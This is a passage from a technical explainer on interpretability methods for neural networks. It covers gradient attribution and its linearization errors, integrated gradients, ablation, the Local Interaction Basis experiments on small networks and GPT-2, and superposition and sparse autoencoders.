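$$\underbrace{y(x + \delta) - y(x)}_{\text{true effect}} - g \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

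where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. They find that most of the error comes from the response of the downstream network. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

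Zhang and Wang add the second-order term, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and propose using the ratio of that term to the first-order estimate to flag unreliable estimates. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For D, the ratio flags the error, but adding the second-order term corrects little of it. Moving D from $+1$ to $-1$ changes $y$ by $-4.00$. The first-order estimate is $-0.0036$ and the second-order term is $-0.0363$, so the ratio is about 10. The corrected estimate is $-0.04$, which is still 99% short. Their multi-step version splits the change into smaller steps and recomputes the derivatives at each, so it can reach the steep part in the middle.

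### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, also follows the function across the whole change. It starts from a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. For D at $+1$, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is $2\tanh(5) = 2.00$.

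The result is a score for each coordinate on one input. To get a set of directions, one can replace $g$ in the matrix $G$ with the path-averaged gradient. With the mean activation as the baseline, that gradient is $(0, 2, 5, 2.00)$ for every input in the example. Its squared entries still rank C first. After whitening, they become 0, 4, 0.25 and 4.00, which are the contributions to the output variance, so path averaging and whitening together solve the example.

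They solve it by evaluating the network at values of D between $-1$ and $+1$, where no real activation lies. Training does not directly constrain what the later layers do there, so odd behavior around zero could change the average without reflecting how the network ordinarily operates. The attribution of D also depends on the baseline, and is 4.00 with a baseline of $-1$ but zero with a baseline of $+1$. *Wired for Overconfidence*, a 2026 study of the circuits behind inflated confidence in language models, avoids an artificial zero by integrating between a corrupted text and the original one, but the points in between are still artificial.

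The choice of path is partly a convention. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, the straight path gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number throughout. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

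Finally, the integral needs enough steps. As D goes from $-1$ to $+1$, 90% of the change happens in the middle 30% of the path, and a coarse sum can put most of its steps on flat stretches. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) addresses this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

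### Averaging before squaring

A direction can push an output up in one context and down in another. Suppose $y = 3EF$, where $E$ is $+1$ in a plain sentence and $-1$ in a negated one, and $F$ measures how favourable an adjective is. The slope along $F$ is $+3$ in plain sentences and $-3$ in negated ones. Half of the texts are negated, so the slopes average to 0, while their squares average to 9.

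The general relation is

$$\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}] = \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[g]^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(g).$$

A method that starts by averaging gradients keeps only the first term on the right. This is a concern for any technique based on an averaged Jacobian, including the Jacobian lens that researchers have applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Squaring the slopes before averaging keeps them from cancelling but discards their signs. A direction with a slope of $+3$ in every text also has a mean square of 9, so we cannot tell from $G$ that the effect of $F$ depends on negation. To find that out, we would have to sort the texts by context, which requires already suspecting the right context, or examine the gradients one by one. Squaring doesn't help us find D, because its two slopes have the same sign and are both close to zero.

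### The choice of output

A is useless for this $y$, but it could be essential for another output, such as the probability of a different token. $G$ ranks directions only for the chosen output. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains a separate predictor to detect a concept from activations, computes $\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$ for that predictor, and uses the top eigenvector to steer the model. The eigenvector is a direction the predictor is sensitive to, and steering then tests whether the language model uses it too.

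The model's own loss is a common choice because it covers every token, but it weights the tokens unevenly. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the loss is $-\log p$ and the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -(1 - p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $1 - p$ is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Because $G$ squares this factor, a token at $p = 0.5$ contributes 2,500 times as much as one at $p = 0.99$ with the same gradient of the log-odds. $G$ therefore mostly describes the directions that matter when predictions are uncertain, and a direction that reliably makes predictions correct and confident can nearly vanish from it.

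*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to training documents, discusses log-odds as an alternative for this reason. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the model's final scores cannot shrink to zero as $p$ approaches 1. But the layers between an earlier activation and those scores can still saturate. If $y$ in the four-direction example were the log-odds of a token, the gradient would still miss D.

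In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) computed the loss version of $G$ at 19 points during the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They measured how much of the squared gradient fell in subspaces that linear probes had found for 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech. They compared each share with that of a random subspace of the same dimension, then subtracted the result for a control probe trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, about 90% of these differences were positive from step 64 onward, so the loss was usually more sensitive along the linguistic probes' directions than along the control probe's.

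For part of speech, however, the measure peaked early in training and then declined, while the probes still detected the property well. This may be because the loss gradient shows where a change would still alter the loss, which need not be where the model stores information it relies on. Wang and colleagues warn against citing the measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a coordinate instead of taking a derivative. If we set each coordinate of the example to its mean, one at a time, the squared change in $y$ is 0 for A, 4 for B, 0.25 for C and 4.00 for D. Ablation needs no whitening because it moves each coordinate by as much as that coordinate varies.

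The mean of D is 0, again a value that D never has, so the later layers may respond strangely to it. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly worry that deleting pixels may lower the score because the network has never seen such an image. Swapping in the value of D from another text avoids this problem if the combination with the other three coordinates is also realistic. It always is in the example, because the coordinates are independent, but in a language model they are not, so a swap can produce an unrealistic combination.

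Removing one direction at a time also misses backup copies. If a network stores the same yes-or-no fact as 0 or 1 in two coordinates, $P$ and $Q$, and computes $\max(P, Q)$, setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 erases the fact. Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates would take 294,528 ablations per text, and a backup can involve more than two coordinates.

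A more basic limitation of ablation is that it can score a direction but does not propose one, and a 768-dimensional space has infinitely many. *The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023) offers a compromise by building its matrix from average finite differences instead of gradients. The difference between $D = +1$ and $D = -1$ gives a slope of 2, so the method can detect D. It is also more robust than ordinary active subspaces when the function is noisy or not smooth, a weakness Constantine and colleagues had noted for step-like functions. However, finite differences along each coordinate need hundreds of additional runs for every activation, whereas a backward pass yields all 768 slopes at once.

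### A Jacobian that reproduces one input

A Jacobian can also reproduce a model's output almost perfectly on the input where it is computed. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows this for models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings does not give the model's output vector, so Golden froze the nonlinear parts of the network at their values on the given text: the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the MLP gates. The rest of the network is linear, and the resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

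The activation function Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, is an example. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing $\sigma(x)$ at 0.88 turns the function into $0.88x$, which gives the same output at $x = 2$. Multiplying $x$ by the true derivative there, 1.09, would give 2.18. At $x = -2$, the frozen version gives $-1.76$, but Swish gives $-0.24$. The frozen slope is also the average slope of Swish between 0 and 2, so for a single unit of this kind, freezing matches integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

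Reproducing one output is a weak test of an explanation, because for any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^{\top} / \lVert x \rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, whatever the network does. Golden's stronger evidence is the content of the matrices. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular vectors dominate, and many of them decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". These vectors tell us something about this prediction, but freezing the attention weights and gates leaves out how the network arrived at them, and they will be different on the next text. Golden had to compute a new matrix for every sequence, and reports that the matrix would be extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space.

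Golden also steered models by using a matrix computed on one text to carry that text's subject into another. Mixing a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" into an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same technique turned a trip to Arizona into a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon, whereas the unaltered model's answer was just the Grand Canyon.

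## The Local Interaction Basis, from modular addition to GPT-2

Each of Golden's matrices describes a single text. To explain a model in general, a linear method needs one set of directions that works across many texts. In May 2024 a team led by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested a candidate, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which combines PCA with gradients to make up for the weaknesses of each. It had some success on two kinds of small network but failed on two language models.

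Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that a network has at most as many features as dimensions and that individual neurons are the wrong axes for finding them. They considered superposition plausible but preferred to start with the simpler hypothesis. In a project summary, they add that they wanted to bet on an approach whose success did not depend on other research in the field.

### Parameters that make no difference

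The theory behind LIB concerns weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks are hard to interpret partly because many of their parameters could change without affecting what the network computes. Suppose a layer computes $p = Wf$ from an activation $f$. By the chain rule, the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to one weight is

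$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial p_i}\, f_j.$$

If the activations never extend along some direction, the weights that read from it can take any value without affecting the output. If the output never depends on some direction of $p$, small changes to the weights that write to it have no effect either. A basis without these directions should contain fewer features, and more of them should matter.

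To find such a basis, the theory approximates the curvature of the loss as a product of two averages, one over activations and one over Jacobians. This treats activations and Jacobians as independent, and layers as nearly independent of each other. Both assumptions are strong, as stated in the companion paper. But if no two directions are equally important, the resulting basis does not depend on the original coordinates, except for the signs of its axes. In a network with only linear layers, it also gives the sparsest possible description, in which each feature affects at most one feature in the next layer.

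### Building the basis

At each layer, Bushnaq and colleagues first run PCA on the activations, drop directions with essentially no variance, and whiten the rest. The default cut-off is $10^{-15}$, so this step keeps nearly all of the low-variance directions that a truncated PCA would discard.

For each of $n$ inputs $x$, they then compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened directions. The right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians are the eigenvectors of

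$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x) = V^{\top} \Lambda V.$$

The full transformation from an activation $f$ to its LIB features $\hat{f}$ is

$$\hat{f} = Cf, \qquad C = \Lambda^{1/2}\; V\; \big(D^{1/2}\big)^{+}\; U\; H.$$

The factors act from right to left:

| Factor | What it does |
|---|---|
| $H$ | subtracts the average activation |
| $U$ | rotates to the principal components |
| $(D^{1/2})^{+}$ | drops directions without variance and divides the others by their standard deviations |
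| $V$ | rotates to the right singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians |
| $\Lambda^{1/2}$ | multiplies each direction by its singular value, which removes those that the next layer ignores |

Bushnaq and colleagues give each activation an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so that a matrix can subtract the average. The $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero entries of $D^{1/2}$ and leaves the zeros as they are.

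After whitening, the variance of each LIB feature equals its entry in $\Lambda$. That entry is variance times squared sensitivity, with the whole next layer as the output, so the method would still miss D in the four-direction example.

Bushnaq and colleagues compute the basis backwards from the last layer, where they only centre the activations and rotate them to the principal components. For each earlier layer, they use derivatives of the features already computed for the next layer. Those features are scaled by importance, so a direction is given little importance if it only affects something that later layers ignore. They also tried a global version, which differentiates the last layer instead of the next one, and got similar results on modular addition and one of the language models.

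In a transformer, an activation at one token position can affect the next layer at many later positions. To avoid computing a derivative for every pair of positions, the team adds up the next layer's values over all positions with random signs and differentiates the sum. When the derivative is squared, the cross terms between different positions cancel on average, so the result is an unbiased estimate of $M$. Even so, 500 sequences of text took about 24 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small.

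### Interaction graphs

To study how features in neighbouring layers affect each other, the team also built an interaction graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each pair of features in adjacent layers. The weight of an edge is the root mean square, over the data, of an attribution computed with integrated gradients.

If a basis matches the network's computation, each feature should depend on only a few others, so most edges between features should be removable. To remove an edge, Bushnaq and colleagues recompute the receiving feature with the sending feature set to zero, but use the sending feature's real value when computing the other receiving features. They remove the smallest edges first and count how many must remain to keep the network's performance within a set limit. A small edge can turn out to be important, so the count depends on how well the edges are ranked.

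They also searched the graphs for modules, groups of features with many strong connections to each other and few to the rest. A module might correspond to a distinct part of the network's computation.

### Modular addition

The first test used small transformers trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already understood this task well. Such networks often learn an algorithm that represents numbers as positions on a circle and scores each candidate answer $a$ with a sum of waves,

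$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x + y - a)}{113}\right),$$

over a few frequencies $k$. Every wave peaks at the correct answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is a very narrow margin. With frequencies 49, 38 and 36, which matter most in one of the networks, the correct answer scores 3 and its neighbours about $-1.8$.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points, and all reached 100% accuracy. Between the attention module and the MLP, they searched the first 25 directions of the PCA and LIB bases for features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Across the five networks, they counted 14 in the PCA basis (their list adds up to 15) and 3 in the LIB basis. These directions appear to hold information that no later layer uses, which LIB should remove.

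Just before the output, PCA kept many irrelevant directions, while LIB kept none. This result is weaker evidence for LIB because, as the team points out, one could run PCA after the output matrix, which already discards directions that don't affect the output.

The LIB features were not clearly easier to interpret than the PCA features. The team counted how many of the ten most important directions in each layer had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency. LIB had 74 across the five networks and PCA had 68, but one network accounts for LIB's lead. In the other four, PCA had 63 and LIB had 61.

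The results for interactions were also mixed. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention module in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. In the network the team chose to showcase, the modules mostly separated the frequencies after some tuning of the search for modules. The modules in the other networks were less clear.

### Animals and vehicles

The second test used five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 47–48% of the test images correctly, compared with 41% for a simple linear classifier. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in all five networks. About 25 edges per pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

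In each layer, LIB also found one direction that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. The team measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle. The final layer's direction reached 0.932, close to the full network's 0.946.

The animal–vehicle label explains only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could have had some other use. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value to the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

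The size of this gain is plausible because the original network identifies the broad category correctly 88.2% of the time. If it makes the finer distinctions equally well on the remaining images, correcting every confusion between animals and vehicles would raise accuracy from 47.6% to about 47.6/0.882, or 54%. The intervention also removed the unexplained variance without visible harm, so that variance was probably noise. The intervention is stronger evidence than the AUROC because it shows that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

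### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance in the first four LIB directions. The first separates the initial token from the rest, and the second increases steadily with position. The third and fourth oscillate with position and together trace a helix. PCA gave very similar directions, so the gradient step added little here.

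Most of the other directions the team examined had no clear meaning. Direction 105 in the sixth block, one of the clearer ones, was highest on the first tokens of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but it was also moderately high on many pieces of unrelated text. Direction 109 was highest on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and lowest on tokens like "cos". Neither pattern explained the values in between.

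The interaction graph was no clearer. Some of its edges reflected known facts about GPT-2. For example, the direction for the initial token strongly affects the normalization step because that token has an unusually large norm, and the position directions influence most of what the attention module writes. Otherwise, the team could make little sense of the dense connections across attention modules and MLPs, and found no evidence that the graph was modular.

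In both the PCA and LIB bases, 80–95% of the interactions in a layer could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. LIB did slightly better in some early attention modules and most MLPs, but the differences were noisy. Two sets of 768 features have 589,824 possible interactions, so removing 95% of them would still leave about 29,000, compared with the roughly 25 that the image classifiers needed.

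The other language model, TinyStories-1M, has about a million parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on simple children's stories. LIB interactions were consistently sparser than PCA interactions across its attention modules and MLPs, but the team found no interpretable features or modules in this model either.

### Possible explanations for the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues had assumed that language models store their features in a basis with at most one feature per dimension, but they now suspect this is wrong. That fits the overall pattern, since a few frequencies or broad visual categories could easily fit into a small network, whereas 768 directions seem too few for everything GPT-2 tracks in web text. The team also judged sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret, although it did not measure this. But the small networks differ from language models in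 other ways that could also explain the results.

One possible explanation is insufficient data. For GPT-2, PCA used 50,000 sequences, about 51 million tokens, but the Jacobians used only 500 sequences. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 500 times in the PCA data but only 5 times in the Jacobian data. For TinyStories-1M, Bushnaq and colleagues used 50,000 sequences for the Jacobians and still could not interpret the features, which is some evidence against this explanation. More data might have made GPT-2's interactions sparser, but they did not expect a useful improvement and did not test this.

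A more serious problem is that LIB can fail even when a network has no more features than dimensions. Suppose that, after whitening, the next layer reads the direction $(1, 0)$ in half of all texts and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the other half. Averaged over all texts, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$. LIB would return these directions, although the next layer reads neither of them. Two dimensions have room for both features, but LIB misses them because singular vectors must be orthogonal and these features are not. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that using one averaged basis for the whole dataset is a guess. They know that singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for a single input, but have not proved it for many inputs.

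Orthogonality after whitening also means that no two LIB features can be correlated over the data. The waves in modular addition are exactly uncorrelated over all possible pairs of inputs, but properties of ordinary text are often correlated. For example, legal vocabulary and long sentences tend to occur together, so they cannot both be LIB features.

The Local Interaction Basis can also blend features of nearly equal importance. If two directions have the same entry in $\Lambda$, any rotation of the pair is equally valid. In modular addition this is harmless when the pair is a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, since any mixture of them still has that frequency. In GPT-2, some of the hundreds of directions may be close enough in importance that sampling noise determines how they mix.

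Massive activations break the assumption that activations and sensitivities are independent, which may help explain why the direction for the initial token ranks first in GPT-2. They explain the hundreds of other directions less convincingly, since they mostly lie along a single direction.

Linearization could also have caused LIB to miss saturated features like D. That would make the explanation incomplete, but it would not by itself account for why high-ranking directions are hard to interpret. The similar results from the global version do not rule out a problem with linearization, because that version relies on the same kind of derivative.

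The evidence against LIB is therefore stronger than the evidence for superposition. The experiment shows that one basis of uncorrelated directions, built from averaged Jacobians, does not make these two language models interpretable. A basis of correlated features could still exist, and so could directions that change with context. The team did not run the same edge-removal tests on an overcomplete method, which allows more features than dimensions, so the experiment cannot show that such a method would have done better.

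### From activations to weights

Several members of the team went on to study overcomplete methods. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's output. Bushnaq later questioned the premise that LIB shares with sparse autoencoders, arguing in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay from Apollo Research, extends this criticism to methods that study activations in isolation.

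The group's later work returned to the weights, where the theory behind LIB began. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method for splitting a network's parameters into components so that only a few are needed on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply a successor to a four-layer language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

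$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each part reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. Singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions are orthogonal and it has no more parts than the rank of the matrix. The new method drops both restrictions. It also takes the rest of the network into account without relying on a derivative alone, because training removes parts and penalizes any change in the output.

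The method uses about 205 parts per token position, out of 9,972 that are active somewhere in the data. With all the parts included, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts that the method rates as important for each token raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02. Some of the parts rated unimportant clearly matter in combination, because a long enough search can find ways of partially removing them that completely change the model's output.

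These results do not settle whether the features outnumber the dimensions. Each layer has six weight matrices, each with a rank of at most 768, so their ranks add up to at most 4,608. No layer has more than 3,709 active parts, so the method used fewer parts per layer than an ordinary singular value decomposition could have supplied, even though it had room for more than twice as many. Individual matrices may still have more parts than their rank. Several matrices also read from the same residual stream, so the directions they read could together outnumber its 768 dimensions.

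## More features than dimensions, and how a sparse autoencoder recovers them

The Local Interaction Basis does not allow for superposition. A space with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly orthogonal, and a network could assign a feature to each of them. These features would interfere with each other, producing false alarms like the one a happy mood caused along the cat direction. How much this interference matters depends on how often features are active at the same time.

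### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their inputs were lists of artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress such a list $z$ into an activation $x$ with fewer entries, and then restore it:

$$x = Wz, \qquad \hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b).$$

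Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimized the squared error between $z$ and $\hat{z}$, weighted by each feature's importance.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored only the five most important features, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were always active, but stored more than five when the features were sparser. As sparsity increased, it first put pairs of features at opposite ends of the same direction, starting with the less important ones, and then used other arrangements.

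An example with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. The features are equally important, and each is active with probability $p$. If the network stores only the first feature and predicts the average for the second, its mean squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores them as opposites, so that $x = z_1 - z_2$, it can recover the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This is exact unless both features are active at once, so the mean squared error is only $p^2/3$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when $p < 4/7$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with the second feature dropped.

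Without the ReLU, the second reading would be $-z_1$ whenever only the first feature is active, and the error would rise to $2p/3$, at least twice the error of dropping a feature.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated how many dimensions each stored feature takes up. As the features became sparser, this number fell unevenly, staying for long stretches at 1 and then at 1/2, where the network stores about 60 features in opposite pairs. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as 2/3, where three features form a triangle in a plane, and 2/5, where five form a pentagon.

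When the network had to represent 5 equally important features in 2 dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. When one feature was active more often, the others moved away from it. When it was active much less often, the network dropped it and the other four collapsed into two opposite pairs.

These networks show that training can produce superposition, but their task rewards storing as many features as possible, and a language model's task may not. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their setup.

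### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is also a good test for the methods in the earlier sections. Take five unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_5$ in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and suppose that exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1 and equal probability. The vectors add up to zero, so the average activation is zero and the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i w_i^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

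The variance is 0.5 in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. Keeping two components reproduces every activation exactly, with a reconstruction score of 1 and a splice cost of zero, but two axes cannot match five features one to one. If the first axis lies along $w_1$, the second is positive for features 2 and 3 and negative for features 4 and 5.

Gradients do not help. Suppose each of the next layer's five outputs responds only to its own feature. When feature $i$ is active, the only nonzero gradient is along $w_i$, so the average of $gg^{\top}$, summed over the outputs, is again 0.5 times the identity. The gradient of the first output alone would give $w_1$ exactly. Repeating this for each output would give all five directions, but it requires knowing in advance which outputs correspond to single features, and the five directions would not be a basis for the plane.

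A simple nonlinear readout can separate the five features. The dot product of the activation with $w_1$ is 1 if feature 1 is active, 0.309 if feature 2 or 5 is, and −0.809 if feature 3 or 4 is. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, and dividing by 0.69 restores the value 1. The same procedure works for the other four features. The trained pentagons use much the same method, with a slight negative bias that removes interference.

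The readout can fail when two features are active together:

| Active features | Activation | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_1$ | feature 1 at 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | $w_1 + w_2$ | features 1 and 2 at 1.45 each |
| 1 and 3 | $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$ | feature 2 at 0.45 |

When two neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are active, the readout finds the right features but overstates their values. It does worse when features 1 and 3 are active, because $w_1 + w_3$ is 0.618 times $w_2$. The readout then reports feature 2, which is inactive, and misses features 1 and 3.

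A better readout could not fix this, because if features can take any value between 0 and 1, the same activation could come from feature 2 at 0.618 or from features 1 and 3 at full strength. Superposition works in the toy model because such ambiguous combinations are rare. If the five features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, some pair of non-neighbouring features is active together in only about 1% of inputs. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active in 81% of inputs.

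### The sparse autoencoder

We chose the readout for the pentagon by hand, knowing the five directions. For a language model nobody knows the directions or how many there are, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from activations alone. It consists of an encoder, which computes the latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{z} = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d \hat{z} + b_d.$$

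The encoder reads latent $i$ along the direction in row $i$ of $W_e$, and the latent contributes the direction in column $i$ of $W_d$, written $d_i$ below, to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. The pentagon readout has this form with five latents, where row $i$ of $W_e$ is $w_i/0.69$, every entry of $b_e$ is $-0.31/0.69$, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is $w_i$. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) use GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,896 latents, 22 for each dimension.

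The standard training objective has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\hat{z}_i|\,\Big].$$

With so many latents, the autoencoder could minimize the first term without finding any features. It could use two latents for each dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, and copy every activation perfectly. The second term, an L1 penalty, discourages this by penalizing the sum of the latents' values. Penalizing the number of active latents would be ideal, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The columns of $W_d$ usually have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

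Penalizing the latents' values instead of the number of active latents makes those values too small, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. If a single latent represents a feature with true value $v$, training minimizes $(v - \hat{z})^2 + \lambda\hat{z}$, and the minimum is at $\hat{z} = v - \lambda/2$. Every active latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears.

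Several newer designs avoid it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) notes that SAE designs commonly differ in the function $\sigma$ applied after the encoder's linear part. The table compares three designs on a token for which the linear part outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3.

| Variant | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | set negative values to zero | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
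| TopK, with $k = 2$ | keep the $k$ largest values | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 0.5 | keep values above the threshold | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, so it needs no L1 penalty and causes no shrinkage. But it uses the same number of latents for every token. In the pentagon, $k = 2$ would be one too many whenever a single feature is active, and the second latent would be a neighbour at 0.309. JumpReLU lets the number vary and keeps the full size of any value that passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.31, it would output 1 for feature 1 of the pentagon without rescaling. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide which latents are active and how large they are.

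### Many small subspaces

An SAE is nonlinear in a limited sense. The encoder selects a set of latents, $A(x)$, and this selection depends nonlinearly on the activation. Once it has done so, the reconstruction is an ordinary weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i \in A(x)} \hat{z}_i\, d_i.$$

Activations with the same active latents therefore have reconstructions in the same flat subspace, which has at most as many dimensions as there are active latents. The encoder is also linear on those activations, apart from a constant, so the autoencoder is nonlinear only because the set of active latents changes between activations.

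PCA projects every activation onto one subspace, while an SAE has a separate small subspace for each set of latents that can be active together. In the pentagon example with one active feature, PCA can keep a single line, which loses half the variance, or the whole plane, which doesn't separate the features. The SAE uses five half-lines from the origin, one for each feature. With 16,896 latents and 32 active at a time, there are about $10^{100}$ possible sets, though real text would use only a tiny fraction of them.

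This makes a comparison between 32 principal components and 32 active latents uneven. PCA describes every activation with 32 numbers along the same directions. An SAE's description also has to include which 32 latents are active, which takes about 330 bits, or about ten more numbers at 32-bit precision.

### What sparse coding theory guarantees

As Barez and colleagues point out, SAEs build directly on decades of research into sparse coding, the problem of writing a signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the features:

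- They are sparse, so only a few are active in any one activation.
- They are one-dimensional, so a single direction and a single number describe each of them.
- They are additive, so the activation is the sum of the contributions of the active features.

A feature can be a complex property of the text. Elhage and colleagues expect features to be nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The circular representation of weekdays violates this linearity assumption.

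Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish between recovering the feature values when the dictionary is known and recovering the dictionary itself. When the dictionary $W$ is known, every code with at most $k$ active features is uniquely determined by its activation exactly when the spark of $W$, the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent columns, is greater than $2k$. This is because if two different codes gave the same activation, $W$ would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so $W$ would have a set of at most $2k$ linearly dependent columns.

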